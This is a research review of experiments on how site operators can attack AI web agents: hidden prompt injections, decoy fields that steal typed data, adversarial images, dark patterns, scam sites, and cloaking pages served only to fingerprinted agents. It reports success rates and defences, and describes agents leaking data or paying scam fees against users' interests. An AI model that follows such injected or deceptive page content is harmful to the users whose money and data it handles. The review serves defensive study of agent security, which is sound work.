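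One attack can also involve two of the routes. The attacks through polyfill.io and the WordPress plugins began with a sale, then reached thousands of honest site owners through a contaminated library. In the kettle example, the user may be right to trust the shop's owner and still be at risk from a supplier of one of its scripts, or from whoever buys that supplier.

These cases include only attacks that somebody caught, so they may make detection look faster than it is. They also can't show how often a sale leads to an attack, because people rarely report harmless sales.

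None of these cases involves a site owner, employee or contractor editing pages to mislead an AI agent. The polyfill.io script targeted people on phones, and an agent with an ordinary desktop browser would probably have received a normal page. The postmark-mcp package exploited AI agents but did not alter the model's decisions. The assistant sent the email it was asked to send, and the tool added a recipient. Snyk likewise classes the attack as a backdoor in code, not a manipulation of prompts.

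The WordPress attack is the closest match to Xu and colleagues' malicious developer. The buyer disguised a hostile change as routine maintenance, apparently for profit, and the altered sites showed special content to Google's crawler, Googlebot. Unlike Googlebot, which only collects pages for a search index, a web agent can spend its user's money. To use the same method against web agents, an attacker would have to recognise them among the site's visitors and show them content that changes what they do.

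## Experiments with instructions hidden in a page

Xu and colleagues tested their malicious-developer scenario by hiding text in web pages and measuring how often an agent obeyed it. The pages came from Mind2Web, a collection of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. The researchers chose 440 tasks in finance, medicine, housing and cooking where a wrong action could have serious consequences, then developed the attack on 240 and tested it on the other 200.

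SeeAct, the agent under attack, handles each step in two stages. The model first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words. It then reads the page's HTML and turns that description into an exact action on one element. The hidden text was in HTML attributes, such as labels for screen readers, that don't appear in the screenshot, so it could affect only the second stage.

### Training on the agent's responses

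The researchers first had GPT-4 write candidate attack texts, ran the agent on pages that contained them, and recorded which ones it followed. They then trained a smaller language model on these results to write the attacks. When trained only on the texts that had worked, this model reached an attack success rate of 69.5% against SeeAct running on GPT-4V. Training it on the failures as well raised the rate to 97.5%. In one example, changing a single pronoun made a failed attack work.

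Simpler attacks that didn't require the attacker to train a model also succeeded fairly often against the same agent. Texts that people had written for an earlier study succeeded 45.4% of the time, and texts that GPT-4 wrote without feedback from the agent succeeded 64.3%.

The table gives the ASR in percent for each field.

| Test | Finance | Medicine | Housing | Cooking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
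| Texts developed and used on GPT-4V | 100.0 | 94.4 | 97.6 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| Texts developed and used on Gemini 1.5 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4V, with a new target swapped in | 100.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4V, with the text in a different HTML attribute | 98.0 | 94.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4V, with the text moved to another position | 26.0 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 71.0 |
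| GPT-4V texts reused on Gemini 1.5 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

The last four rows include only attacks that had already worked, so they measure how well a successful attack survives a change. When the target was swapped, 98.5% still worked, so a developer could resell one text to a series of companies. But about three-quarters of the finance attacks stopped working when the text came before the targeted element instead of after it, so an ordinary redesign of the page could disable an attack by accident.

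Xu and colleagues also tried three defences that add warnings or markers to the agent's prompt, and the mean attack success rate on Gemini stayed at 88.8% or higher.

### When the operator does not know which agent will visit

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Xu and colleagues took 25 successful GPT-4V attacks from each of four fields and used them unchanged on Gemini 1.5. Of the 100 attacks, 18 worked, 15 of them in medicine. None of the 25 finance attacks worked, but with so few trials the true success rate could be as high as about 11%.

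The training seems to have fitted the texts to GPT-4V in particular. On Gemini, texts that GPT-4 wrote without this training had an attack success rate of 28.0%, compared with 18.0% for the trained texts, and did better in three of the four fields. The two sets of trials differ in size, so the comparison is rough. In a third method, the researchers optimised texts on an open model, using its internal parameters, and then tried them on the two closed models. The attack success rate was zero in every field.

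For a site operator, the expected success rate therefore depends on which agents visit. Suppose the operator has prepared a text for GPT-4V and every other visiting agent responds as Gemini did:

> expected ASR = share of GPT-4V agents × 97.5% + share of other agents × 18%

The expected attack success rate is about 58% if half of the visiting agents run on GPT-4V, and about 26% if a tenth do. For a trading site, based on the finance results, the rates would be 50% and 10%.

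The operator could avoid this loss by preparing a separate text for each popular agent, since the attack reached 99.8% on Gemini when the researchers trained it there. But the operator would need access to each agent in advance, might have to retrain the text whenever a developer changes the model, and would have to recognise the visiting agent to show it the right text. Low transfer between agents therefore makes the attack harder and gives some protection to people who use unusual agents.

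This evidence covers one pair of models in one direction. Xu and colleagues did not test whether attacks made for Gemini work on GPT-4V, or whether an attack still works after its target model is updated. The second question matters more to an operator who plans to leave a hostile edit in place for months.

### Stealing what the agent types

Liao and colleagues had earlier attacked SeeAct with hand-written text to obtain personal data. They selected 177 steps from Mind2Web that require the agent to enter personal data, such as a name or an email address. They added a decoy input field to each page, usually invisible, with text presenting it as the right place for the information. If the agent typed there, a script sent the data to an outside server, and the agent could carry on with its task.

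The 70% that other papers often quote is the best of 72 combinations of model, design and position on the page. With the same model and design, the average over all positions was 38%, and the worst position gave 4%. A site owner can test positions and keep the best one, so 70% is a reasonable estimate of what a careful attacker could have achieved against that agent, while 38% is closer to what an attacker who didn't test positions would get.

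The weakest of the three models Liao and colleagues tested, a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, never leaked in more than 16% of trials. But without any attack it completed only 10% of the steps correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-4V. They conclude that more capable models are also more vulnerable. Their results show that an agent needs some skill before anyone can exploit it, but they are weak evidence about much more capable models, because only three models were tested and one of them could barely use a web page.

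The attack never stole the user's full request while the added text was invisible. Liao and colleagues attribute this to SeeAct's two stages. The first stage uses only the screenshot, so the agent was already set to type a name or an address before the hidden text could have any effect. When they made the text faintly visible, GPT-4V typed out the full request in up to 16% of trials, but the other two models still never did.

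This explanation fits poorly with later results from Xu and colleagues, who used equally invisible text to change the word that SeeAct typed. The results may differ because Xu and colleagues trained their texts on the agent's responses, while Liao and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Replacing one company's name with another may also be a smaller change than replacing a name with a whole request. In either case, a two-stage design does not reliably protect the agent from hidden text.

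After nearly every successful theft, the agent got the next step right, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

### Changing the picture

Wang and colleagues tested whether their pixel changes could make agents that receive only screenshots click on a randomly chosen spot, using 212 real and 500 artificial pages. Five small open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) did so in 96.3% to 97.5% of trials. Visible pop-ups with written instructions succeeded at most 34.5% of the time on the same models.

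The main obstacle was that a computer adjusts colours to suit its monitor before it takes a screenshot, which distorts the attacker's chosen pixel values. Earlier pixel attacks ignored this adjustment and scored zero when Wang and colleagues applied them to web pages. Their own attack includes a model of the adjustment for each type of monitor. When the user's request was a paraphrase of the expected one, the attack success rate on one set of pages fell only from 98.8% to 95.7%.

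*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less control. The attacker is an advertiser or seller who can change one picture of about 300 by 300 pixels on an otherwise legitimate page. The researchers used an image generator to alter the picture so that it still looked ordinary but steered the agent towards the attacker's choice of action. In 163 tasks with four open-weight models, SeeAct's first stage described the attacker's chosen action in 95.0% to 98.3% of trials. In 70.2% to 97.2% of trials, the attack also succeeded at the second stage, where the agent chose the button or link the attacker intended.

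A site's owner controls every picture on the site, so this result suggests an owner would not have to alter the whole page. Preparing one picture took about an hour of computing. Dai and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare pairs of screenshots and pick the malicious one. The results in their table add up to 22 comparisons out of 300 in which participants picked the *MIRAGE* version. The other screenshot always contained a rival attack, so the study shows that this attack is less conspicuous than the others, but not how many people would notice it on its own.

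Both picture attacks require access to the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not test closed models because they lacked the computing power, and Dai and colleagues list the lack of such tests as a limitation. Xu and colleagues' third method did not transfer from an open model to closed ones, which is a reason to doubt that the picture attacks would, though that method used text. For now, these results apply to users who run an open-weight model, and the site owner would still need to know which one.

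### One step and a finished task

All the rates so far are for single steps. Xu and colleagues counted a success when the agent's next action exactly matched the one the attacker wanted. The agent worked on saved pages, so it never had to find the right page or complete the order afterwards. Xu and colleagues say they scored steps because agents at the time finished so few tasks.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that buying the kettle takes ten steps, that the attack changes one of them, and that the agent must complete the other nine correctly for the wrong kettle to arrive. If r is the chance that the agent gets an ordinary step right, then

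> chance of a completed wrong order = 0.975 × r⁹

In Liao and colleagues' experiment, SeeAct with GPT-4V got 78% of steps right without an attack. At that rate, the attack would produce a wrong order in about 10% of cases. If the agent got 99% of steps right, the same attack would produce a wrong order in about 89% of cases. The calculation assumes that the agent cannot recover from a mistake, so it somewhat underestimates how often the agent completes a task. An agent that became more reliable without becoming more resistant to attack would therefore make the attacker's work much easier.

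The 70% figure for data theft needs to be adjusted down less, because the theft is complete as soon as the agent types the address into the wrong field, even if the order later fails. But the figure only covers cases where the agent has already reached the right form, because the researchers filled in the earlier actions themselves.

In *WASP*, Evtimov and colleagues tested agents with 21 attacker goals, such as deleting the user's project or changing the email address on the account. Agents started on the attacker's goal up to 86% of the time but achieved it at most 17% of the time. Evtimov and colleagues call this gap "security by incompetence", because the agents were often not skilled enough to do what the attacker wanted.

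Later papers do not always distinguish the two rates. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) reports *WASP*'s attack success rates as 16% to 86% without mentioning that these agents had only started the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states that it counts every diversion as a success, as a precaution. This is sensible for testing a defence, but it overstates the damage to users.

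*WASP* may also understate the danger because, in one of its tasks, an agent asked to comment on a reported software problem can do so without reading the description that contains the attacker's text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes a stricter version of the task, in which the agent has to read the description to write the right comment. Shopping is more like the stricter version, since an agent can hardly choose a product without reading its page.

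### Attacks that adapt, and agents that finish

*MUZZLE*, by Syros and colleagues, automates the search for attacks. Its system monitors the agent during an ordinary task, finds the parts of the page that most influence the agent, and places attack text there. If the attack fails, the system changes the text or its position. The attacker is again an ordinary user, but one who can also set up other websites, so a site's owner could do everything in these experiments and more.

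The main test ran the Browser Use agent with GPT-4o on 11 combinations of task and attacker's goal, five times each. The agent started on the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and finished it in 18. The table adds comparisons with other models and a second agent, Agent-E. The totals in the table's first row include the results in the other two rows for Browser Use with GPT-4o.

| Agent and model | Test site | Runs | Started the attacker's goal | Finished it |
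|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | All | 55 | 43 | 18 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Forum | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4.1 | Forum | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Browser Use, Qwen3-VL-32B | Forum | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| Browser Use, GPT-4o | Software projects | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Agent-E, GPT-4o | Software projects | 15 | 9 | 7 |

On the forum, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL started on the attacker's goal slightly less often than GPT-4o, but they finished every time they started. They therefore lacked the protection there that Evtimov and colleagues attributed to incompetence. Each model had only 15 runs, so the exact rates are uncertain.

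Agents running on GPT-4o left some attacks unfinished for more than one reason. On the software site, the Browser Use agent never managed to install a webhook, a setting that would have sent project data to the attacker. Syros and colleagues blame the long and complicated form, though Agent-E, also running on GPT-4o, completed it once. On the forum, four of the five unfinished attacks involved deleting the user's account. The model often stopped partway through these and returned to the user's task, apparently because it recognised that the action was destructive. A more skilled model would get through the form but might still refuse to delete the account.

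A dishonest shop may face neither obstacle, because putting a more expensive kettle in the basket takes few steps and doesn't look destructive. In these experiments, too, GPT-4o complied more readily when the harmful action looked routine. It resisted direct instructions to reveal a password, but it typed the user's name and password into a fake login page in four of five runs when the attacker presented this as a verification step.

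The agent's design also made a difference. Agent-E divides the work between a planner and a second component that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it could not detect when the other component had started following the attacker's instructions. Browser Use, which has a single model that both plans and acts, sometimes recovered partway through.

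Some of the attacks crossed from one site to another. In one run, an agent that was supposed to handle reports on the software site logged in to the forum with stored credentials and deleted the user's account there. Across the two cross-site tests, the agent started on the attacker's goal in nine of ten runs and completed it in three. Such attacks could give a hostile shop owner access to users' accounts on other sites.

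### How far the early rates still hold

None of the experiments in *AdvAgent*, *EIA*, *WebInject*, *WASP*, *MUZZLE* or *MIRAGE* used a model released in 2026. The newest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025. Syros and colleagues note that none of the agents they attacked had a dedicated defence against prompt injection. None of these studies repeated Xu and colleagues' training against a newer model. The 97.5% was therefore measured on GPT-4V in one framework and would be a poor estimate for a current commercial agent.

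Dai and colleagues repeated two of the older attacks and found much lower success rates. *EIA* succeeded in SeeAct's first stage in 9.2% to 13.5% of trials, down from 70% in the original experiment. Most of that drop probably comes from the choice of model. Dai and colleagues used only small open-weight models, and the original experiment had also found rates of 16% or less with a small LLaVA model. They also changed the attack's aim from stealing data to triggering a particular click or selection.

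The drop for *WebInject* is harder to attribute to differences between models, because three of the models were the same in both studies. With Llama 3.2, the ASR fell from 97.2% to 34.4%. Dai and colleagues had to rebuild the attack because its code was unavailable, and they asked for a described action instead of a click at fixed coordinates. Either change could have weakened the attack. A published attack might also work less well for an operator who copied it into a different setting.

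However, a low success rate for an old attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Syros and colleagues compared *WASP*'s fixed text with their own adapted texts on three test sites, with ten runs on each. The fixed text succeeded in 20% of runs and the adapted texts in 86.7%. The comparison favours their system, because they chose goals that it had already achieved, but testing with the fixed text alone would have made the same agent look far safer than it was. Adapting the text took about 15 minutes in total in the one successful search for which they give timings, so an operator could repeat the process whenever a new version of an agent appeared.

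## Experiments with pages that mislead without giving instructions

The attacks in the previous section planted something in a page to control the agent's next action. A site operator can also work against the user through the page's ordinary content, because the operator writes the form, the price, the default settings and the product claims. The kettle shop could preselect a $6 warranty, show a "was" price it never charged, or add a date-of-birth field to the checkout. A person would see the same page as the agent, and it would contain no message to an AI system.

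### Forms that collect more than the task needs

*Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports tests of twelve recent models in three harnesses on malicious websites. The sites rely only on simple page design, without deceptive design, and cover hundreds of page types and visual styles and thirty ways of collecting data. Frontier agents gave up sensitive data even when their prompts explicitly told them not to share it. Guardrail classifiers, separate models that label content as safe or unsafe, had difficulty detecting the sites.

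Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *"I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam"*, measured a similar threat. They gave four models a user profile with a social security number, a payment card and a password, then sent them to 91 fake sites. Some of the sites contained injected text, so the results don't measure page design alone. Without privacy guidance, agents submitted at least one of the most sensitive items in 72.7% of sessions. The rate ranged from 54.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 93.1% for Gemini 3 Flash.

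Most of the sites came in pairs that differed in one design choice. Whether injected text was visible, hidden or disguised as a system message had an effect of 1.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The same agents leaked nothing on ten benign sites that requested the same information. Roy and colleagues take this as evidence that agents don't fill in every form. However, they define a leak as a sensitive value reaching an attacker's server, and a benign site presumably has no such server, so the definition alone may explain the result.

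Prompting the agent to stop before each submission and consider whether the site was safe reduced the leak rate to 49.4%. Even then, agents that had called a site suspicious still submitted critical data in 35.9% of sessions. In one session, Llama 4 Scout submitted a social security number and card details, then ended the session by writing that it strongly suspected a scam.

### Deceptive design, tested on agents and people

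Dark patterns are deceptive designs that were developed to work on people. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested them on six agents and on 200 people with experience of using websites. The study used 600 generated tasks on artificial sites and 100 tasks archived from real ones. Each task had a goal, such as buying a bouquet for under $30, and a dark pattern that the visitor could avoid, such as preselected premium shipping.

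On the generated sites, the designs worked in 59.6% to 78.5% of runs with agents and 31.0% of runs with people. When the researchers removed the designs, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks and none made the unwanted choice. On the archived sites, the designs worked 55.0% to 71.4% of the time with agents and 33.4% with people. The paper's abstract gives a rate of over 70% for both sets, but only one of the six agents exceeded 70% on the archived sites.

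The table shows how often each type of design worked on the generated sites, in percent.

| Type of design | Example | Agents, lowest to highest | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | An add-on ticked in advance | 50.0–86.2 | 54.5 |
| Urgency | A countdown, or a claim that stock is running out | 50.0–87.5 | 22.7 |
| Misdirection | A question with a confusing double negative | 47.4–65.6 | 23.3 |
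| Social proof | A notice that many people are viewing the item | 60.0–94.1 | 17.7 |
| Obstruction | Easy sign-up but difficult cancellation | 85.7–100.0 | 44.0 |
| Forced action | An account that seems compulsory but isn't | 45.5–72.2 | 33.8 |

People fell for pre-ticked add-ons about as often as the best agent did. The gap between people and agents was much wider for social proof, perhaps because experienced shoppers have learned to ignore notices about how many others are viewing an item. So a shop that wants to divert agents without annoying its human customers might do better with a false popularity notice than with a pre-ticked warranty.

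Countdowns and similar cues had no measurable effect in Roy and colleagues' study, in apparent conflict with the urgency figures from Cuvin and colleagues. The results may differ because Roy and colleagues measured whether agents submitted personal data, whereas Cuvin and colleagues often measured which product an agent chose. In one of the product tasks, a pop-up warned that a particular air fryer would soon be gone. The agent closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion might be a sign of a worthwhile product, and bought the air fryer. It apparently treated the warning as information about quality, which would matter when choosing a product but not when deciding whether to enter a password.

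Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a lower rate in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. They built a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site with 14 deceptive designs that they could switch on and off. One design on the shop automatically added a warranty to the basket with the product. When only one design was switched on, six agents, tested across three models, fell for it 41% of the time on average. Some designs that had no effect alone worked in combination with others. The study did not compare agents with people.

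Part of the difference may arise because Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each generated task and used the result to make the design harder to avoid, although they did this only once per task. That can't be the whole explanation, because the archived designs worked more than half the time even though nobody had tuned them against agents. Ersoy and colleagues also included older academic agents, which may have failed at some tasks before the design could affect them.

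Xu and colleagues' hidden texts mostly failed on a second model, but Cuvin and colleagues' 600 pages worked on all six agents at broadly similar rates, so a site operator using these designs would not need to know which agent was visiting. The operator also runs less risk, because hidden text written for AI agents is good evidence of intent, whereas many honest-looking shops have pre-ticked boxes.

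### Whether better agents fall for more

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that larger models and longer reasoning make agents more susceptible to misleading designs. When they raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit from 256 to 16,384 tokens, the designs' success rate rose from 37.6% to 71.2%. Ersoy and colleagues likewise found that the agents that performed best at ordinary tasks were the most vulnerable.

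However, the agent with little reasoning also failed at most of its tasks. It completed the user's task in 16.4% of runs, and the design worked in 37.6%. These add up to 54.0%, so in at least 46% of runs neither happened. With more reasoning, the user's task succeeded in 26.9% of runs and the design in 71.2%, which add up to 98.1%. If no run counted as both, the design's share of the runs with an outcome was

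> short reasoning: 37.6 / (37.6 + 16.4) ≈ 70%
>
> long reasoning: 71.2 / (71.2 + 26.9) ≈ 73%

The agent's judgement hardly changed, and most of the increase came from the agent more often getting far enough to be misled. The smallest Qwen model in the study also often failed to get that far, and about half of its runs ended in neither outcome. A user would still lose more money with the better agent. But apart from individual cases such as the air fryer, the results are weak evidence that reasoning itself makes agents easier to deceive.

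### False claims and what the agent can compare them with

In another of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, two air fryers cost $882.90 each, but the page showed one as reduced from $1,669.99. An agent told to buy the best one chose the one shown as reduced, reasoning that the sale suggested better value or quality. The kettle shop could also invent an old price.

The same approach failed in *ClawSafety* (2026). The researchers made 12 versions of a web dashboard with false figures, including some that looked professional and were off by only a few digits. None misled any of the frontier models, because the agent had local files with the correct values. The researchers eventually succeeded with a page that left the data correct but changed how the agent interpreted it.

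The two results are consistent, because false figures failed when the agent had a record to compare them with, and in the air fryer task it had none. A shopping agent usually knows what its user wants and how much the user will pay, but not what the shop charged last month. It could look for the price elsewhere, though agents may not do so unless prompted. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explicitly allowed two agents to consult other websites while dealing with suspected scams, but neither did so in 100 attempts.

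They also tested false signs of trustworthiness by removing invented reviews, security seals and team pages from fake sites. Agents then fell for the scams 5 percentage points more often. The difference was not statistically conclusive, but it does not support the idea that these signs make agents trust a site. A notice about a popular product may still affect which product an agent buys once it has accepted the site.

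### Scams and the limits of the user's permission

*ScamWorld* is a collection of 363 working copies of websites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams, with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The researchers tested six recent models in the same harness. An agent counted as deceived if it took the harmful final step, such as sending a payment, whatever it told the user afterwards. Deception rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

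In *ScamWorld*, agents proceeded in 28% of the scams that involved payments, but in only 2% of those that sought passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The 2% is far below the 72.7% that Roy and colleagues measured for sensitive data. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, since *ScamWorld* includes Claude Haiku 5.5 while Roy and colleagues used Haiku 4.5. But the sites, tasks and definitions also differ, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate how much the models improved.

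The payment cases are closer to what a dishonest shop would want. In one, a rental site told the agent to send a $150 deposit to a private owner and stated that it would not count towards the rent. The agent questioned this but paid anyway. Agents named a specific risk in 45% of the cases where they went ahead. They most often justified going ahead by citing the user's request, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. In the kettle example, a $32 kettle and a $6 warranty cost $38 together, so an agent could reason that the $40 limit covers both. However, the study found no clear link between an explicit budget and going ahead after a concern, so removing the limit from the request might not help.

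When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them during a task. The models could evidently recognise many of the signs but did not always act on them during an ordinary task. Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites might be scams, lowered deception by 24 percentage points across three models and lowered completion on legitimate sites by 3 points.

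These sites are in some ways easier to resist than a trusted shop with a hostile edit. The researchers made sure that every site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step, and for about half of the sites they had to add it themselves. Agents also stopped early on many sites. In 817 of the 1,700 cases in which an agent stopped and warned the user, it did so before the decisive evidence was on the screen. Without those 817 cases, agents went ahead in

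> 492 / (2,262 − 817) ≈ 34%

of cases, compared with 22% overall. An established shop that changes one term during maintenance would give an agent little reason to stop early, so the higher figure may be the better guide. It is still rough, because leaving out the early stops also removes many runs by the most cautious models.

### Where persuasion ends and an attack begins

A shop that puts its most profitable kettle at the top of the page is trying to influence the buyer, but few people would call that an attack. Cuvin and colleagues define a dark pattern as a deliberate attempt to deceive or manipulate, built into the interface. They exclude accidental bad design and advertising, where law and convention restrict deception. This definition suits a researcher who builds the page, but an agent visiting a shop cannot observe the owner's intent.

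If the shop never charged $64 for the kettle, "was $64" is deceptive whether a person or an agent reads it. A pre-ticked warranty is harder to classify because the page may describe it accurately. It depends on whether the user agreed to the warranty. Someone who asked for one named kettle did not ask for a warranty, even if the total stays under $40. Some agents are designed to compare an order with the user's request before allowing payment.

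A vague request makes this comparison less useful. If the user asks for "a good kettle", almost any kettle qualifies, so the shop can influence the choice without contradicting the user. In such cases, Cuvin and colleagues assume what a typical user would want. For example, they count the design as successful if the agent was supposed to buy a bouquet and also bought a vase.

It seems reasonable to call a page an attack on a web agent if it relies on a false claim or leads the agent to a result that the user's request excludes. Under this rule, the rental deposit is an attack and a truthful "bestseller" badge is persuasion. The rule is less satisfactory when an owner adds truthful badges because agents give them too much weight. The user may then get a worse kettle even though no one lied or exceeded the request. Improving the agent's judgement is probably a better remedy than banning truthful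 badges, which would also affect honest shops.

### Why a filter for instructions finds nothing

A filter against prompt injection looks for text that tries to give the agent orders. The words "Card number", "Was $64" and "Add two-year cover" are not orders, and honest shops use them too. The obstacle goes beyond wording. Let d be any filter that reads a page h and decides whether to block it. Suppose that an honest shop and a dishonest one serve exactly the same page, but only the honest shop ever charged $64. Then

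> d(h from the honest shop) = d(h from the dishonest shop)

so the filter has to pass both or block both. It could separate them only with information from outside the page, such as a record of past prices.

A filter can still catch deception that leaves visible signs if it looks for deception rather than instructions. Cuvin and colleagues had a second model identify deceptive elements and warn the agent about them, which reduced the designs' effectiveness by 28.6% on average. Putting definitions and examples in the agent's prompt reduced it by 12%. The warnings helped most against urgency and social proof, where the signs are obvious, and less against misleading wording that looked like a normal part of the site.

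### The same agents against both kinds of attack

Most studies test either injected instructions or deceptive design, so differences in attack success rates between the two may come from the agents or tasks. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same agents, with 158 injection tasks and 187 deceptive-design tasks. The agents comprised six open-source harness configurations combined with seven models, plus two commercial systems. Each attack task had a harmless twin that required the same interaction. If an agent completed neither task, the researchers excluded the attack task instead of counting it as a successful defence.

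Across the open-source agents, injection attacks succeeded 33.5% of the time and deceptive design 35.3%. The table gives the attack success rates for each agent in percent, averaged over the seven models for the open-source agents.

| Agent | Injected instructions | Deceptive design |
|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Browser Use, text only | 35.4 | 37.1 |
| Browser Use, with screenshots | 40.6 | 36.2 |
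| Agent-E | 25.2 | 23.0 |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 8.0 | 24.0 |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Claude Computer Use | 16.7 | 22.1 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 14.3 | 25.5 |

The harness affected both rates more than the model did. Injection rates varied by 41 percentage points between open-source harnesses but by only 10 between models (averaged over the harnesses). For deceptive design, the ranges were 31 and 24 points. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 lowered the deceptive-design rate from 46.6% to 34.0% but left the injection rate almost unchanged, at about 36%, so a newer model alone can't be relied on to make an agent safer. Both commercial systems did better than most of the open-source agents, but they were more vulnerable to deceptive design than to injection, possibly because their developers had concentrated on injection.

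Some tasks in both groups had the trap but no attack text, such as an unexplained credit-card field in a course-selection form. These traps worked about as well as those with attack text. On the injection tasks, their success rate against SeeAct was 50.0% without attack text and 49.4% with it. On the deceptive-design tasks, the rate against the text version of Browser Use was 41.3% without it and 36.3% with it. Judging by the agents' logs, explicit attack wording sometimes appears to have triggered the model's safety training, while an unexplained field seemed to be part of the task. A filter that deleted the attack text but left the field would have done very little to protect agents on these pages.

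Many of the successes that *Harness Matters* attributes to injection may therefore have come from agents filling in whatever field the page showed them. The original experiments by Liao and colleagues, which supplied the pages for these tasks, could have the same problem, although they used older agents and models.

The researchers then changed individual parts of two harnesses, using GPT-4o and 100 sampled tasks. Skyvern 1.0 repeatedly reminds its planner of the user's goal, and removing these reminders lowered the share of remaining attacks it stopped at the planning stage from 70.7% to 54.1%. Agent-E's planner normally works from another component's summary, where a demand from the page can look like a legitimate step. When the planner also received the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks it stopped at that stage rose from 19.4% to 43.6%.

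Reminders do not always work, however. In one test, Skyvern 1.0 had to complete a job application that ended with a credit-card field. It refused to fill in the field and submitted the form, but it did not notice that the submission had succeeded, so it started again. After several rounds it entered the card number, although its prompt had warned it every time not to give out sensitive information.

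## Experiments with pages that change by visitor or by moment

Most of the attacks in the last two sections used a page that was the same for every visitor and did not change while the agent decided what to do. But a site operator, unlike someone who posts a comment, can show agents a different page than people see and can change a page after the agent has read it.

### Pages that only agents receive

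The buyer of the WordPress plugins used cloaking, which means serving different content to different visitors, to show spam only to Googlebot. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) describes how an operator could use cloaking against web agents. The server checks each visitor for signs of automation and sends a hostile page only to those it confidently identifies as agents. People, known security crawlers and visitors it can't classify get the normal page. The hostile page could look identical to the normal one but contain hidden instructions, or it could be entirely different.

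Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, tested an attack that shows AI agents a different page from the one other visitors see, using one internal website with documentation for programmers. When the server identified an agent, it returned a page requiring the agent to authenticate with a secret key from the user's computer. In this design, the agent then gets the documentation, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, tested with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zychlinski reports that the attack succeeded in all cases but does not give the number of trials.

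This demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would work. The models would presumably have followed the instructions on the same page if the server had shown it to everyone, since cloaking hides an attack without making it more persuasive. How much cloaking helps an operator depends on how reliably the server recognises agents.

### How reliably a server can recognise an agent

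Some agents identify themselves. ChatGPT Agent, for example, signs its requests. To recognise the others, an operator can use a fingerprint, a combination of technical details that differs between visitors.

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent six web agents and several older automation tools to their own test sites, and also visited the sites by hand. They trained classifiers to identify the visitor from network and browser details. The server has the network details before it sends the first page. These are the IP address and the opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the visitor's software. Most browser details, such as screen size and the number of processor cores, come from a script that runs once the page has loaded.

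Network details alone were enough to identify every cloud-based agent. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to tell apart from the user because they share the computer's address and often its browser. Some agents offer a stealth mode, but it often made them easier to recognise because the altered details were inconsistent with each other.

All the human visits in this study came from two Linux machines belonging to the researchers. A real shop's customers use far more varied equipment, so the study can't show how often a server would mistake a person for an agent.

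*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven agents with 56 students as they booked a flight, shopped and used a forum. This comparison group was broader, since most of the students would have had different computers. Browser details were less useful here because OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical fingerprints on the same Mac. Behaviour separated them much better. The agents' pointers jumped straight to each target, and several agents pasted their text or typed with only a few milliseconds between keys.

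The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a classifier misses a type of visitor or confuses it with another.

| Study | Details used | When the operator has them | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayolle and colleagues | Network | Before sending the first page | 0.79 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Browser | Once the first page has loaded | 0.93 |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Network and browser | Once the first page has loaded | 0.99 |
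| Wang and colleagues | Browser | Once the first page has loaded | 0.82 |
| Wang and colleagues | Behaviour | During the visit | Nearly 1.00, but 0.63–0.80 on a new kind of task |
| Wang and colleagues | Browser and behaviour | During the visit | 1.00, but 0.93–0.97 on a new kind of task |

The *FP-Agent* classifier reached its best performance after about a minute when it combined browser and behaviour details. Most agents took up to three minutes to do a task, so a shop could serve normal pages at first and change only the checkout. But both studies tested their classifiers only on kinds of visitor that were in the training data, and an operator would be worse at recognising an unfamiliar agent.

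Wang and colleagues also turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents. A site's operator may therefore still be able to recognise an agent that gets past the site's bot protection.

Mistaking people for agents matters more when few visitors are agents. If 100 of a shop's 10,000 daily visitors are agents, and the server recognises 99% of them but also misclassifies 1% of people, it will send the hostile page to 99 agents and 99 people. If the page openly demands a secret key, half of those who receive it are people who might report it. Hidden text is safer for the operator, because people who get the hostile page by mistake won't notice anything.

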